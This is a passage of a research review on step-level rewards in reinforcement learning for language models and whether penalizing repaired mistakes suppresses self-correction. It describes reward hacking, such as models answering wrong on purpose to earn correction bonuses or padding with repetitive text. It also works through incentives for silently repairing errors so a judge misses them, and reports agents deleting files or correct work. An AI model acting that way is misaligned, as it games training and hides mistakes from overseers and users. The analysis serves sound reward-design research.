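With *g* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2, *p* has to be greater than one-third. Without the penalty, any chance above zero would be enough. The penalty therefore eliminates the approaches least likely to succeed first, and a model may need these when the usual methods fail.

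A judge that reads only the prefix might not yet have enough information to determine whether the attempt will work. If it gave every attempt a penalty of 0.2, the average penalty for the test would be 0.2 instead of 0.14.

A neutral label reduces the penalty for exploration but doesn't remove it. If the failed test gets 0 instead of −1, the average label falls only to 0.9, and the expected reward with the test is 0.55, which is enough to make the test worthwhile. But if the dead end takes five neutral steps, the average falls to 9/14, or 0.64, and the expected reward drops to 0.37. A long, reasonable exploration therefore lowers the reward a lot even if the judge marks none of its steps wrong. Leaving neutral steps out of the average would remove this penalty. So would a lenient judge like the two that Fan and colleagues examined, which often gave neutral steps +1.

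### Step rewards that cancel

Reinforcement learning researchers worked on a general form of this problem long before language models. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which extra rewards can guide a learner without changing the best way to do the task. Their answer was potential-based reward shaping, which Klassen (2016) explains in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper. The developer gives every state *s* a value Φ(*s*), called its potential. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns an extra reward of

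*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential, so over a whole trajectory the intermediate potentials cancel and only the first and last remain. *TACO* (2026), which applies the idea to tool-using agents, also states that the potential must be zero at the end of the task. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(start) for every trajectory from the same start, so they can't change which of those trajectories is best.

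The model's chance of success is a natural choice for the potential. Each step's extra reward is then the change in that chance. In the earlier arithmetic example, the slip gets −2/8, the sum built on it gets −1/8, and the repair gets +3/8, which cancels both losses.

If the last potential is the outcome instead of zero, the total still depends only on whether the answer is right. A and B each gain 1/8, while C and D each lose 7/8. Adding these totals to the outcomes gives 1.125 for A and B, and −0.875 for C and D. GRPO normalizes these to advantages of +1 and −1, the same as with outcome rewards alone, so this kind of shaping has no effect when all steps in a rollout share one advantage. It is useful only when each step gets its own credit, because it can then discourage the slip and encourage the repair without penalizing the whole rollout.

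The slip's penalty of 2/8 is how much it lowers the chance of success on average, so a model that almost always catches such slips would receive almost no penalty for them.

Correct-or-incorrect labels don't cancel in this way. Two routes lead from the split in step 1 to the correct product, 408. A clean solution takes two correct steps, for a total of +2. B takes four steps, and its labels add up to 0 under propagation and cessation and −4 under the first-error rule. If the labels were differences in potential, both routes would have the same total because they begin and end at the same point.

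*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the converse of the 1999 theorem. Without further assumptions about the task, the potential form is the only kind of extra reward on moves between states that is sure to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the original reward. Correctness labels therefore carry no such guarantee. They don't always lead to worse behavior, but a developer has to check their effect in each case.

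For a language model, the guarantee is also weaker than it looks. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) defines the state as the question plus all the text so far, so B never returns to its state before the slip, because the false product stays in the text. The cancellation works only if the potential ignores mistakes that no longer matter. The paper uses a reward model's score as the potential and shows that the intermediate scores cancel, which leaves the score of the finished response. If that score is lower because the response contains a repaired mistake, B is still penalized for the mistake at the end.

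Developers also have to estimate the chance of success, and GRPO normalizes rewards in a way the theorem doesn't cover. *TACO* therefore presents the theorem as an argument that its reward is sound, not as a guarantee about its training.

### Making mistakes on purpose

Potential-based shaping penalizes lost progress as well as rewarding regained progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained a learning program to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. As Klassen quotes them, their first experiments rewarded the program for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The program drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

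Klassen gives a small numerical example in which every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the developer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, one move forward and one move back earn 2 − 1 = +1. The bicycle can repeat this pair forever and eventually earn more than it would by reaching the goal. If moving back also loses an extra 3, the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, which is the ordinary penalty for two moves.

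A developer who wants to protect self-correction could end up rewarding unnecessary mistakes. Suppose each correct step and each repair scores +1, and a mistake that the model later repairs scores 0. If training adds up the scores, the model can gain an extra point by adding a mistake such as "17 × 4 = 58" and then correcting it. It can repeat this until it reaches its token limit. Scoring the mistake −1 removes the gain. Averaging the scores instead of adding them also removes it if a repair scores no higher than an ordinary correct step, but a bonus for repairs can bring it back.

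A model can exploit a reward for improvement even if it has only two attempts. SCoRe, a 2024 method by Kumar and colleagues, has the model answer a question, tells it that there may be an error, and has it answer again. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained their own version for comparison. In its second stage, each right answer earns 1, and the second attempt also gets a bonus of 10 × (*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two attempts. The totals are:

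| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |

If the first attempt gets credit for what follows, a model that can answer correctly gets far more reward by answering wrong first. The bonus resembles a difference in potential but omits the term for the move from the question to the first answer, which should be 10 × *r*₁. With that term, two right answers would total 12 and a wrong answer followed by a right one would total 11, so deliberately answering wrong first would no longer increase the reward.

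SCoRe has some protection against this. Its first stage penalizes the first attempt for drifting from the original model, and its second stage rewards a correct first answer. Still, Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing models in their codebase exploit a reward for correcting a flawed first answer by making that answer worse. Their own method uses a different reward from SCoRe's but also rewards such corrections, and they check for this exploit by tracking first-answer accuracy.

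### Keeping quiet about mistakes

Penalizing mistakes could also teach the model to correct them without comment, if the judge detects them mainly when the model points them out. A line that begins with "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68" makes the earlier error easy to find. If the model just writes 340 + 68 = 408, the judge has to detect that the numbers have changed. None of the sources discussed here tests whether training has this effect, but it follows from the way the reward works.

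Suppose a judge using propagation and cessation notices the slip 90% of the time if the model admits it and 30% of the time if it doesn't. With *w* = 1, a repaired solution earns 1.33 when the judge notices the slip and 2.00 when it doesn't. An unrepaired one earns −0.67 or 1.00. The expected rewards are:

| What the model does after the slip | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Admits it and repairs it | 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 2.00 = 1.40 |
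| Repairs it silently | 0.3 × 1.33 + 0.7 × 2.00 = 1.80 |
| Leaves it | 0.3 × (−0.67) + 0.7 × 1.00 = 0.50 |

The model still gets more reward for repairing the slip than for leaving it, because the outcome reward is given for the right answer, but it gets the most for repairing the slip without saying so. Writing "wait" may help the model find and fix the error, in which case silence would lead to more wrong answers. If admitted repairs always work, silent repairs still get a higher average reward with these numbers when they work more than about 70% of the time.

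The size of the incentive depends on the gap between the two detection rates, which may be small for a judge that checks every calculation. The gap is probably larger for agents, whose mistakes are often harder to see. All six judges that Wan and colleagues tested missed most of the real errors in computer use. If an agent sends a report to a customer by mistake and then quietly sends it to the right colleague, it completes the task, and such a judge may well pass every step. Had the agent admitted the mistake, someone could have asked the customer to delete the report.

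## What training experiments show about self-correction

No study appears to have isolated the effect of step-correctness scores on a model's ability to correct itself. Several experiments measure something related, such as reflective phrases or response length. In some of them that measure stays flat or falls, but each of these results has another plausible explanation. The worry that first-error labels teach models not to repair their mistakes is still based on the arithmetic of the rewards rather than on measured damage.

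### What would count as evidence

The key measure is the recovery rate, the share of mistakes that a model later repairs. A convincing experiment would measure it before and after training on step scores, and compare the change with that of a control model trained only on outcomes. Both models should have the same starting point, tasks, number of updates and length limit.

Training can also reduce the number of mistakes, so counting repairs is not enough. In this invented example, a solution is right if it has no mistake or its mistake is repaired, and wrong otherwise.

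| | Solutions with a mistake | Mistakes repaired | Repairs per 100 solutions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 30 | 70% |
| After training, model A | 10% | 50% | 5 | 95% |
| After training, model B | 20% | 25% | 5 | 85% |

Both trained models make five repairs per 100 solutions, and both are more accurate than they were before training. Only model B has become worse at repairing mistakes, and this decline can't be detected from the repair count or the accuracy.

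In *GTAGym* (2026), a set of 150 video-game tasks for AI agents, agents recovered from 179 of 565 first errors (31.7%). The true rate could be higher, because cases where the recording or the budget ran out too early count as failures to recover.

A recovery rate can still mislead if each model is tested only on its own mistakes. Training may remove the easy mistakes and leave the hard ones, which lowers the rate even if the model repairs mistakes as well as before. The rate can also rise because a model learns to make easy mistakes that it can then fix. This happened in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), where rewarding only the improvement from the first answer to the second often made the first answer worse.

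Testing every model on the same mistakes avoids both problems. The experimenter writes the beginning of a solution, puts an error in it, and has each model continue. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes such a test and also checks whether models recover more often just because their answers are longer. Before reinforcement learning, the model recovered from 8.8% of the corrupted beginnings. Making it write more, without reward training, raised this to 17.9% at best, and pushing further in the same direction lowered it to 7.3%. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's recovery rate was 7 to 14 percentage points higher than that of the best of these length controls at the same average length.

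Counts of words such as "wait" are much weaker evidence, because they also include checks that accomplish nothing. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses a finer measure, classifying each backtrack as invalid, valid, correct or perfect. This measure still doesn't give a recovery rate, because it leaves out mistakes after which the model never backtracked.

### Recovery under outcome rewards

In the best-known case of growing reflection, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, without step scores. It rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, and reported that the model's responses became longer and more reflective as training went on. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek's reasons for deciding against PRMs as the difficulty of dividing reasoning into steps, limited generalization, inefficient training, and reward hacking, in which a model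 raises its reward without doing the task better. The list doesn't include concern about suppressing self-correction. DeepSeek also didn't report a matching run with a PRM, so its results show that reflection can grow without step scores, but not that step scores would have prevented it.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured recovery directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO and outcome rewards on two tasks. In FrozenLake, the model must cross a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the unit test results and revises its code.

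They then planted mistakes. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the case if it took the agent farther from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the program, and they kept the case if it then passed fewer tests. The original and trained models continued from the same states.

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Success after a planted mistake, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
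| Success after a planted mistake, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Planted-mistake states where the trained model chose the better next action | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose the better next action | 42.8% | 46.8% |

Outcome rewards made the model better at recovering from mistakes but slightly worse at ordinary steps. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the planted mistakes are only a stand-in for real ones. Test results in DeepCoder-MT also help reveal the planted mistakes, so the model may improve less at finding mistakes without such feedback.

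The outcome-only control matters because a model trained on step scores can improve on its starting point and still show signs of suppression. If such a model went from 38.6% to 45% on FrozenLake, for example, it would have gained only about half as much as the outcome-trained model.

Zhu and colleagues also trained models with process rewards, but they compare those runs by task success within a limited number of turns. On FrozenLake, they could calculate the exact value of every action, and using these values as rewards helped most when the model had few turns. These values measure an action's prospects from the current position, so they would already credit a good repair, and the experiment can't show how correctness labels affect training. They also had GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong language model, rate each action from 0 to 10 before the agent carried it out. They conclude that even a strong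 judge can't consistently provide good step rewards across tasks.

### Conditional Reward Modeling and reflective phrases

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) come closest to reporting suppressed reflection, in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 math problems, using step rewards from three kinds of reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset: an ordinary PRM, PQM (which learns to rank neighboring steps), and their own method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM).

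Their self-reflection score counts phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" per 1,000 tokens. It rose steadily under CRM but barely grew under the PRM and PQM. It is reasonable to guess that the PRM and PQM suppressed self-reflection, because the Math-Shepherd PRM that Yang and colleagues tested rejected almost three-quarters of the correct solutions that contained repaired mistakes.

However, the PRM and PQM runs also failed in a way that has little to do with repairs. Their rewards rose sharply while the responses became extremely repetitive, and accuracy on MATH500 collapsed early. Repetition alone can lower a score that counts reflective phrases per 1,000 tokens. A response with six such phrases in 2,000 tokens scores 3, but adding 4,000 tokens of repeated text lowers the score to 1, even though all six phrases remain.

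Adding up positive step scores rewards extra steps, which probably encouraged the padding. CRM removes this incentive because its rewards are never positive. The reward for step *t* is

*rₜ* = log(1 − *h*(*t*))

Here *h*(*t*) is the estimated probability that step *t* puts the right answer out of reach, given that it was within reach before. A step gets 0 if *h*(*t*) is 0, and a negative value otherwise.

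In the arithmetic example, suppose CRM estimates a 25% chance that the slip in step 2 is fatal. The slip then gets a reward of log(0.75), or about −0.29. The repair can get at most 0, so it can't offset that penalty. Reflective phrases nevertheless became more common under this reward. That fits the earlier argument that penalizing only the slip doesn't discourage its repair, although more reflective phrases don't necessarily mean that the model repaired more mistakes.

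The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Training reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 71.6 | 10.0 |
| PQM | 72.0 | 13.3 |
| CRM | 77.8 | 43.3 |
| Outcome only | 76.2 | 30.0 |
| CRM and outcome | 80.4 | 33.3 |

CRM did better than outcome rewards on both tests, though the gap on AIME 2024 is four problems out of 30. Zhang and colleagues discuss reflection only for the three reward models, so it is unclear whether CRM led to more reflection than outcome rewards would have, or whether the PRM led to less.

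### Step-GRPO and shorter answers

Training on step scores can also shorten responses, and shorter responses leave less room for backtracking. In *Step-GRPO*, Li and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on a mixture of accuracy, formatting and PRM rewards. They compared several ways to combine step scores into one reward for the whole response.

Their own method, step-attention, is meant to avoid the lowest score's overemphasis on detours. It takes a weighted average of the step scores in which early and high-scoring steps count for more, then divides by a term that grows with the number of steps, *n*:

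reward = (weighted average of step scores) ÷ ln(*n* + *e*)

The next table applies three of these methods to the arithmetic example, again assuming that the PRM scores the slip 0.10 and every other step 0.95. Without the slip, the model could solve the problem in four steps. The step-attention figures use the settings from the paper.

| Solution | Lowest score | Plain average | Step-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
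| No mistake, four steps | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.499 |
| No mistake, six steps | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.439 |
| Repaired mistake, six steps | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.436 |

Taking the lowest step score gives the repaired solution a very low score. Step-attention subtracts only 0.003 for the slip but 0.060 for the two extra steps. Training this way gives a model little incentive to avoid low-scoring mistakes, but it does encourage short solutions. Dropping a repair avoids the same length penalty as dropping an unnecessary check of the same length. When the repair is what makes the answer right, the accuracy reward gives the model a reason to keep it.

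During training, responses grew steadily longer when the reward used the lowest, average or highest step score. With step-attention, they got shorter between training steps 2,000 and 3,300. If using the lowest score had made the model avoid detours, its responses might have shrunk. Their growth is only weak evidence against that idea, because padding also lengthens responses. Li and colleagues report accuracy, PRM scores and token counts, which don't measure how many detours or repairs the responses contained.

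Some of the shortening would have happened without a PRM. Li and colleagues also trained with a rule that favored short correct answers without using step scores. In the middle of training, this rule cut responses from about 6,500 tokens to 5,500, while step-attention cut them from about 7,000 to 5,000.

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, one of the two starting points for training, averaged 11,815 tokens per response on AIME 2024 and got 28.7% right. The version trained with step-attention averaged 2,779 tokens and got 36.7% right. Kang and colleagues found that most reflections leave the answer unchanged, so much of the missing text may have been unnecessary checking. But accuracy can rise while the recovery rate falls, as it did for model B.

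### Rewarding useful reflection

A developer can also score the reflections themselves. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for creative writing and research reports in *R2-Write*. They first trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples in which the model criticizes and revises its drafts. During reinforcement learning, a judge then picked out each passage where the model identified a problem and proposed a solution. A passage earned +1 if the problem was real, the proposed revision suited the task and the final text incorporated it, and −1 otherwise. The average of these scores counted toward the reward only if the final text was at least as good as a reference text.

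The control is unusually good, because Liu and colleagues trained the same model with the same answer reward and no reward for reflection.

| | Answer reward only | With reflection reward |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, writing quality | 82.22 | 83.80 |
| DeepResearchGym, report quality | 7.46 | 7.80 |
| Reflection quality on WritingBench | 0.660 | 0.805 |
| Reflection quality on DeepResearchGym | 0.584 | 0.729 |

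The reflection reward also made the model's thinking 20% shorter. Evidently, less thinking doesn't always make results worse, at least in writing. The improvement in reflection quality is less informative, because it is measured with the same three criteria as the reward.

An average over reflections also can't show whether the model fixes as many problems as before. Suppose it used to write ten reflections, six of them useful, and now writes five, four of them useful. The useful share rises from 60% to 80%, but the number of problems fixed falls from six to four. The model may be missing problems it used to fix, or its first drafts may have fewer problems.

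Backtracking matters more in mathematics, and the full method did not clearly hurt performance there. The model scored 64.8% on AIME 2025, while one trained by ordinary distillation (imitating a stronger model's answers) and reinforcement learning scored 65.5%. The two models had different training examples as well as different rewards, so this comparison is less controlled than the one for writing. *R2-Write* also rewards good corrections directly, so it can't show what happens when a judge penalizes them.

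### A null result in deductive reasoning

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tested a wide range of process rewards on three small Qwen models and two datasets, and none gave a useful training signal. The tasks require a model to derive a conclusion from given statements, or to recognize that the statements don't settle it. The researchers divided the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit markers, and scored the steps using a language-model judge, rules that checked intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. They also tried rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately and together.

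This doesn't show that process rewards suppress self-correction, because Liu and colleagues give no figures for these runs and don't measure repairs. Outcome rewards also failed on one of the datasets. After GRPO training on the algebra problems, all three models got every unanswerable question right and every answerable one wrong, as they would if they always answered "Unknown", in which case there would be no self-correction for the rewards to suppress.

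Adding a correct solution to every group of rollouts did help, and it brought the largest of the Qwen3 models to 99.3% on the algebra problems. These solutions deliberately explore the whole problem and reach the useful path last, so the method reinforced a lot of exploration that wasn't needed for the answer. The difficulty with process rewards in this study seems to have been finding an informative score at all, and it may have had nothing to do with how they treated exploration.

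### Suppression, reward hacking and shortening

A drop in visible self-correction could come from penalties on corrections, reward hacking or ordinary pressure to be brief, and each cause should leave different evidence.

| Cause | Success after planted mistakes | Response length | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties on corrections | Falls behind outcome-only training | Could rise or fall | The gap shrinks when labels credit corrections |
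| Reward hacking | May fall along with accuracy in general | Often rises | Reward rises while accuracy falls, and text may repeat |
| Ordinary shortening | Holds up if mainly idle checks disappear | Falls | An outcome-only run with the same length pressure shows the same change |

Reward hacking best explains the PRM and PQM runs reported by Zhang and colleagues. *Step-GRPO* has an explicit length penalty, so pressure to shorten responses is the simplest explanation for its results. *R2-Write* also produced shorter thinking, but by rewarding useful reflections and penalizing poor ones. These explanations don't rule out suppression of self-correction, because a PRM could both cause repetitive text and discourage repairs, and a length penalty could remove useful corrections along with unnecessary checks.

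Some researchers already design rewards to avoid suppressing self-correction. He et al., for example, label the reflective steps in correct solutions as correct so that training won't discourage them. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.67 percentage points on AIME 2024, or two of the 30 problems. The gain doesn't show that labeling these steps as correct was necessary, because the rest of the reward changed too.

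A direct test would train three copies of one model. The first would get only outcome rewards. The second would also get step scores under the harsher first-error rule, and the third would also get step scores under error propagation and cessation. All three would then continue the same partial solutions, some with planted mistakes and matching ones without. If only the second model recovered from mistakes less often than the first, penalties on corrections would be the likely cause. If both the second and third did, the cause could be reward hacking, the penalty for the original mistake or something else the two step rewards share.

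With recovery rates near 50%, the test would need about 1,600 planted mistakes per model to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. It would also need repeated training runs to separate the effect of the labels from chance differences between runs. Most of what the test requires already exists. Yang and colleagues have trained PRMs on the same solutions with and without labels after the first error, and Zhu and colleagues have a way to plant mistakes and an outcome-only model to compare against.

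## The case for charging recovered mistakes

A developer can credit every repair and still have reasons to penalize the mistake that made it necessary. Rewarding repairs without penalizing mistakes can teach a model to make mistakes on purpose. Some damage is also permanent, failed attempts can mislead a model later, and much reconsidering costs money and achieves nothing.

### Damage that a fix can't undo

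Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar case, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. An agent that admits such a mistake still can't restore the files without a backup.

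*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by what it takes to undo them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Effect of the action | Example | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Opening the wrong menu | None |
| Has an exact inverse | Moving a file to the wrong folder | Usually small |
| Allows only compensation | Booking the wrong flight and paying a fee to cancel | Always above zero |
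| Allows no compensation | Sending a confidential report to a customer | The damage is permanent |

An irreversible action can also do harm beyond its direct damage. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that taking such an action early in a task limits which corrections are possible later.

One reply is that the agent never recovered from these mistakes, so a judge can penalize them by checking the final state, without a special rule for recovered mistakes. But under that check, luck can decide whether a careless action is penalized. Suppose an agent deletes a folder without checking for a backup, then finds one and restores everything. If a backup exists 95% of the time, a final-state check penalizes the deletion in only one run out of 20, and training may include too few of those runs for the model to learn from them. Penalizing every careless deletion, at 5% of the penalty for a permanent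 loss, gives the same average penalty with much less noise.

Corrections can do permanent damage too. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) finds that agents often roll back or delete correct work when users falsely accuse them of a mistake. A judge that credited anything resembling a correction would reward this. The paper also tests a safeguard that doesn't depend on training, in which the software around the agent blocks destructive actions until the agent cites new evidence or the user confirms again. This reduced over-correction by about 72%. For the most dangerous actions, such a block is safer than a penalty alone because it works even when the agent has accepted a false accusation.

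### Failed attempts that stay in the text

When a model drops an approach, the abandoned text usually stays in its context. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested whether this text is associated with wrong answers. They had ten reasoning models answer each of several hundred mathematics and science questions 16 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then turned each chain of thought into a graph and marked the steps in abandoned branches. The failed-step fraction is the share of all steps that are in these branches.

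For all ten models, attempts with a higher fraction were more often wrong than other attempts at the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't explain the result. The fraction also predicted errors more consistently than length or the share of text spent on review. When Feng and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy was roughly 5% to 13% higher than with a random pick.

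This selection would work even if abandoned branches did no harm, because a model that has misunderstood a problem will probably abandon more approaches and also get the answer wrong. To test whether the branches do harm, Feng and colleagues took 240 chains of thought that ended in wrong answers and cut each off after a failed branch. They generated eight new continuations with the branch left in, with it deleted, and with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

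| Model and branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points, but the experiment probably overstates the harm. A model's chance of success at any point is the average of its chances over everything it might write next, so some passages raise the chance and others lower it. The experiment used only chains that ended in a wrong answer, and these are more likely to contain passages that lowered the chance. Deleting almost any passage from them would tend to help. A fairer test would include failed branches from chains that ended in a correct answer.

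*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes how a failure can linger in an agent's context. Let *C* be the context before an action *a* that will fail, and *o* the resulting error message. The "corrective gain" is

*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*)

where π is the probability that the model writes the action. The record of the failure tells the model that the action doesn't work, but it also puts the action's text where the model can copy it. If copying wins, *G* is negative, and the model is more likely to repeat the action after watching it fail. The paper reports that this can happen in agents built on small models.

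Early mistakes may be especially hard to recover from. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated everything before a model's first "Alternatively" as its first step, and had the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, accuracy after the full chain of thought was 40% lower on average. They also gave models a correct solution as their first step, either intact or with the answer changed by 1 or 10. DeepSeek's 7B model finished with the right answer 94.8% of the time after the intact version and 28.5% after the altered one. But the intact version nearly gives away the answer, so this gap also includes the benefit of seeing it.

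LaBoR, a benchmark by Liao and colleagues, more cleanly compares how models do when they start from the question alone and when they start from a flawed first step. With the flawed step, most of the eight models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, or about two to six of the 53 problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing, even though the benchmark includes only flawed steps from which two smaller models had both failed to recover. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that errors often start early and spread, but that a model can sometimes still succeed from the same point.

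Most of this evidence concerns mistakes that models didn't recover from, and the outcome reward already penalizes those. A step penalty can help by identifying where the reasoning went wrong, but that justifies a penalty only as large as the average drop in the chance of success. Penalizing the failed-step fraction directly would also work poorly, because it counts abandoned steps whether or not they are wrong. A model could lower it by sticking with a hopeless approach. For DeepSeek-R1, replacing the failed branch with a summary gave most of the benefit of deleting it, so developers may be able to reduce the harm from failed branches without discouraging models from trying them.

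### Reflection that changes nothing

Over 90% of the reflections that Kang and colleagues examined left the answer unchanged, which is an argument for penalizing checks that change nothing. Models may also give up on good approaches too soon, which *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls "underthinking". On AIME 2024, wrong answers from two reasoning models had 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach than right ones. Over 70% of the wrong answers appeared to contain at least one approach that would have worked.

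That last figure depends on a judge that mistook about 18% of wrong approaches for right ones when Wang and colleagues checked it. If such errors are independent, the judge would mark at least one approach as right in 70% of answers whose six approaches are all wrong.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues is more convincing because it changed the models' behavior. For the first 600 tokens of each approach, they cut the odds of words such as "alternatively" to about a twentieth. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview, and from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 used 5.7 such words per answer instead of 13.8, so many of its switches were evidently unnecessary. But the penalty expired after 600 tokens, so the experiment is evidence against hasty switching and provides little evidence about switching after a fair try. *SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise criticizes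 frequent and hasty switches rather than switching itself.

Newer evidence also links backtracking with failure. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how well models infer explanations from evidence, finds that backtracking near the middle of a chain is more common when the answer is wrong, though this could be because harder problems prompt more backtracking. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) finds that new hypotheses are more frequent and come later in failed reasoning, and suggests that models may start speculating because earlier attempts have failed. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) finds that both too much and too little branching are strongly associated with wrong answers.

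Reflection that seems useless in one solution can still be valuable as training data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions that stopped at the first candidate answer, and on others that continued to the sixth. With the same number of training tokens, the longer solutions raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 percentage points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3. Whether the training solutions contained real corrections or only confirmations made little difference. These results weaken the case for filtering out reflective solutions, but they suggest that models don't learn to correct themselves just by imitating corrections.

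### The price of a detour

Even a successful repair uses time and computing power. Kang and colleagues estimated the value of late reflection by stopping Qwen3-8B after its first or third candidate answer, depending on the problem. The average solution shrank from 15,125 tokens to 11,414, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%. The reflection they cut had therefore used about 128,000 tokens for each additional correct answer, more than the length of eight full solutions. On AIME 2025, the figure was about 100,000 tokens.

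Developers can save more computation by dropping weak attempts early. Liao and colleagues had a PRM score the first 512 tokens of 64 attempts at each problem, continued only the best 16, and took a majority vote. Some of the discarded attempts would presumably have recovered. Even so, average accuracy across four models stayed within 0.1 percentage points of a vote over all 64 or improved slightly, with less than 30% of the tokens.

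However, the cost of generating tokens is a reason to penalize length rather than mistakes. A 200-token mistake and repair costs as much to generate as a 200-token check that finds nothing. Whether either is worth the money depends on how much the user values a right answer. For an agent, the user must also consider the time spent waiting for tools and any fees its actions incur.

### SwAP

Two methods from 2026 penalize unproductive steps on purpose. One is SwAP, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It needs no judge. A program splits the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and, after each step, measures how likely the model would be to write the correct answer at that point. Let ℓₖ be the log of this probability after step *k*, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The step's progress reward is

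Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier ℓ)

A step earns this reward only if it raises the model's confidence to a new high, so a repair that merely restores the confidence lost through a mistake earns nothing.

SwAP also penalizes a solution if its length *L* exceeds *L*₀, the median length of the correct solutions in its group. The total penalty is *P* = (*L* − *L*₀) ÷ *L*₀. SwAP divides this penalty among the steps, and each step's share *wₖ* is proportional to exp(−(ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁)/τ), where τ is a constant. The steps that lowered confidence the most get the largest shares. A step's total reward is Δₖ − *P* · *wₖ*.

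The table applies this to an invented solution that follows the same pattern as the arithmetic example but has steps long enough to score separately. Confidence starts at −2.0, *P* is 0.5 and τ is 1.

| Step | Confidence afterward (ℓ) | Progress reward | Share of penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sound start | −1.0 | 1.0 | 7% | +0.97 |
| 2: slip | −1.8 | 0 | 41% | −0.20 |
| 3: builds on the slip | −2.0 | 0 | 22% | −0.11 |
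| 4: repair | −1.0 | 0 | 7% | −0.03 |
| 5: progress | −0.5 | 0.5 | 11% | +0.44 |
| 6: progress | −0.1 | 0.4 | 12% | +0.34 |

The slip receives the largest share of the penalty, and the repair receives almost none. The repair also gets some credit for steps 5 and 6, as in the per-step version of GRPO. These step scores affect only solutions with correct answers and carry less weight than the outcome. They matter most on easy problems, where nearly every solution is correct.

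SwAP shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 56.3% across six benchmarks and raised its average accuracy from 42.2% to 46.5%. Much of the accuracy gain may come from reinforcement learning in general, since plain GRPO was almost as accurate as SwAP on Qwen3-14B (77.4% versus 77.6%). SwAP used fewer tokens per answer, 4,324 compared with GRPO's 6,975.

How the penalty is distributed matters a lot on hard problems. When Li and colleagues gave the small model a fixed penalty for every step, its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 25.2%, compared with 34.0% under SwAP. Also, giving SwAP's step scores too much weight hurt accuracy most on the AIME tests.

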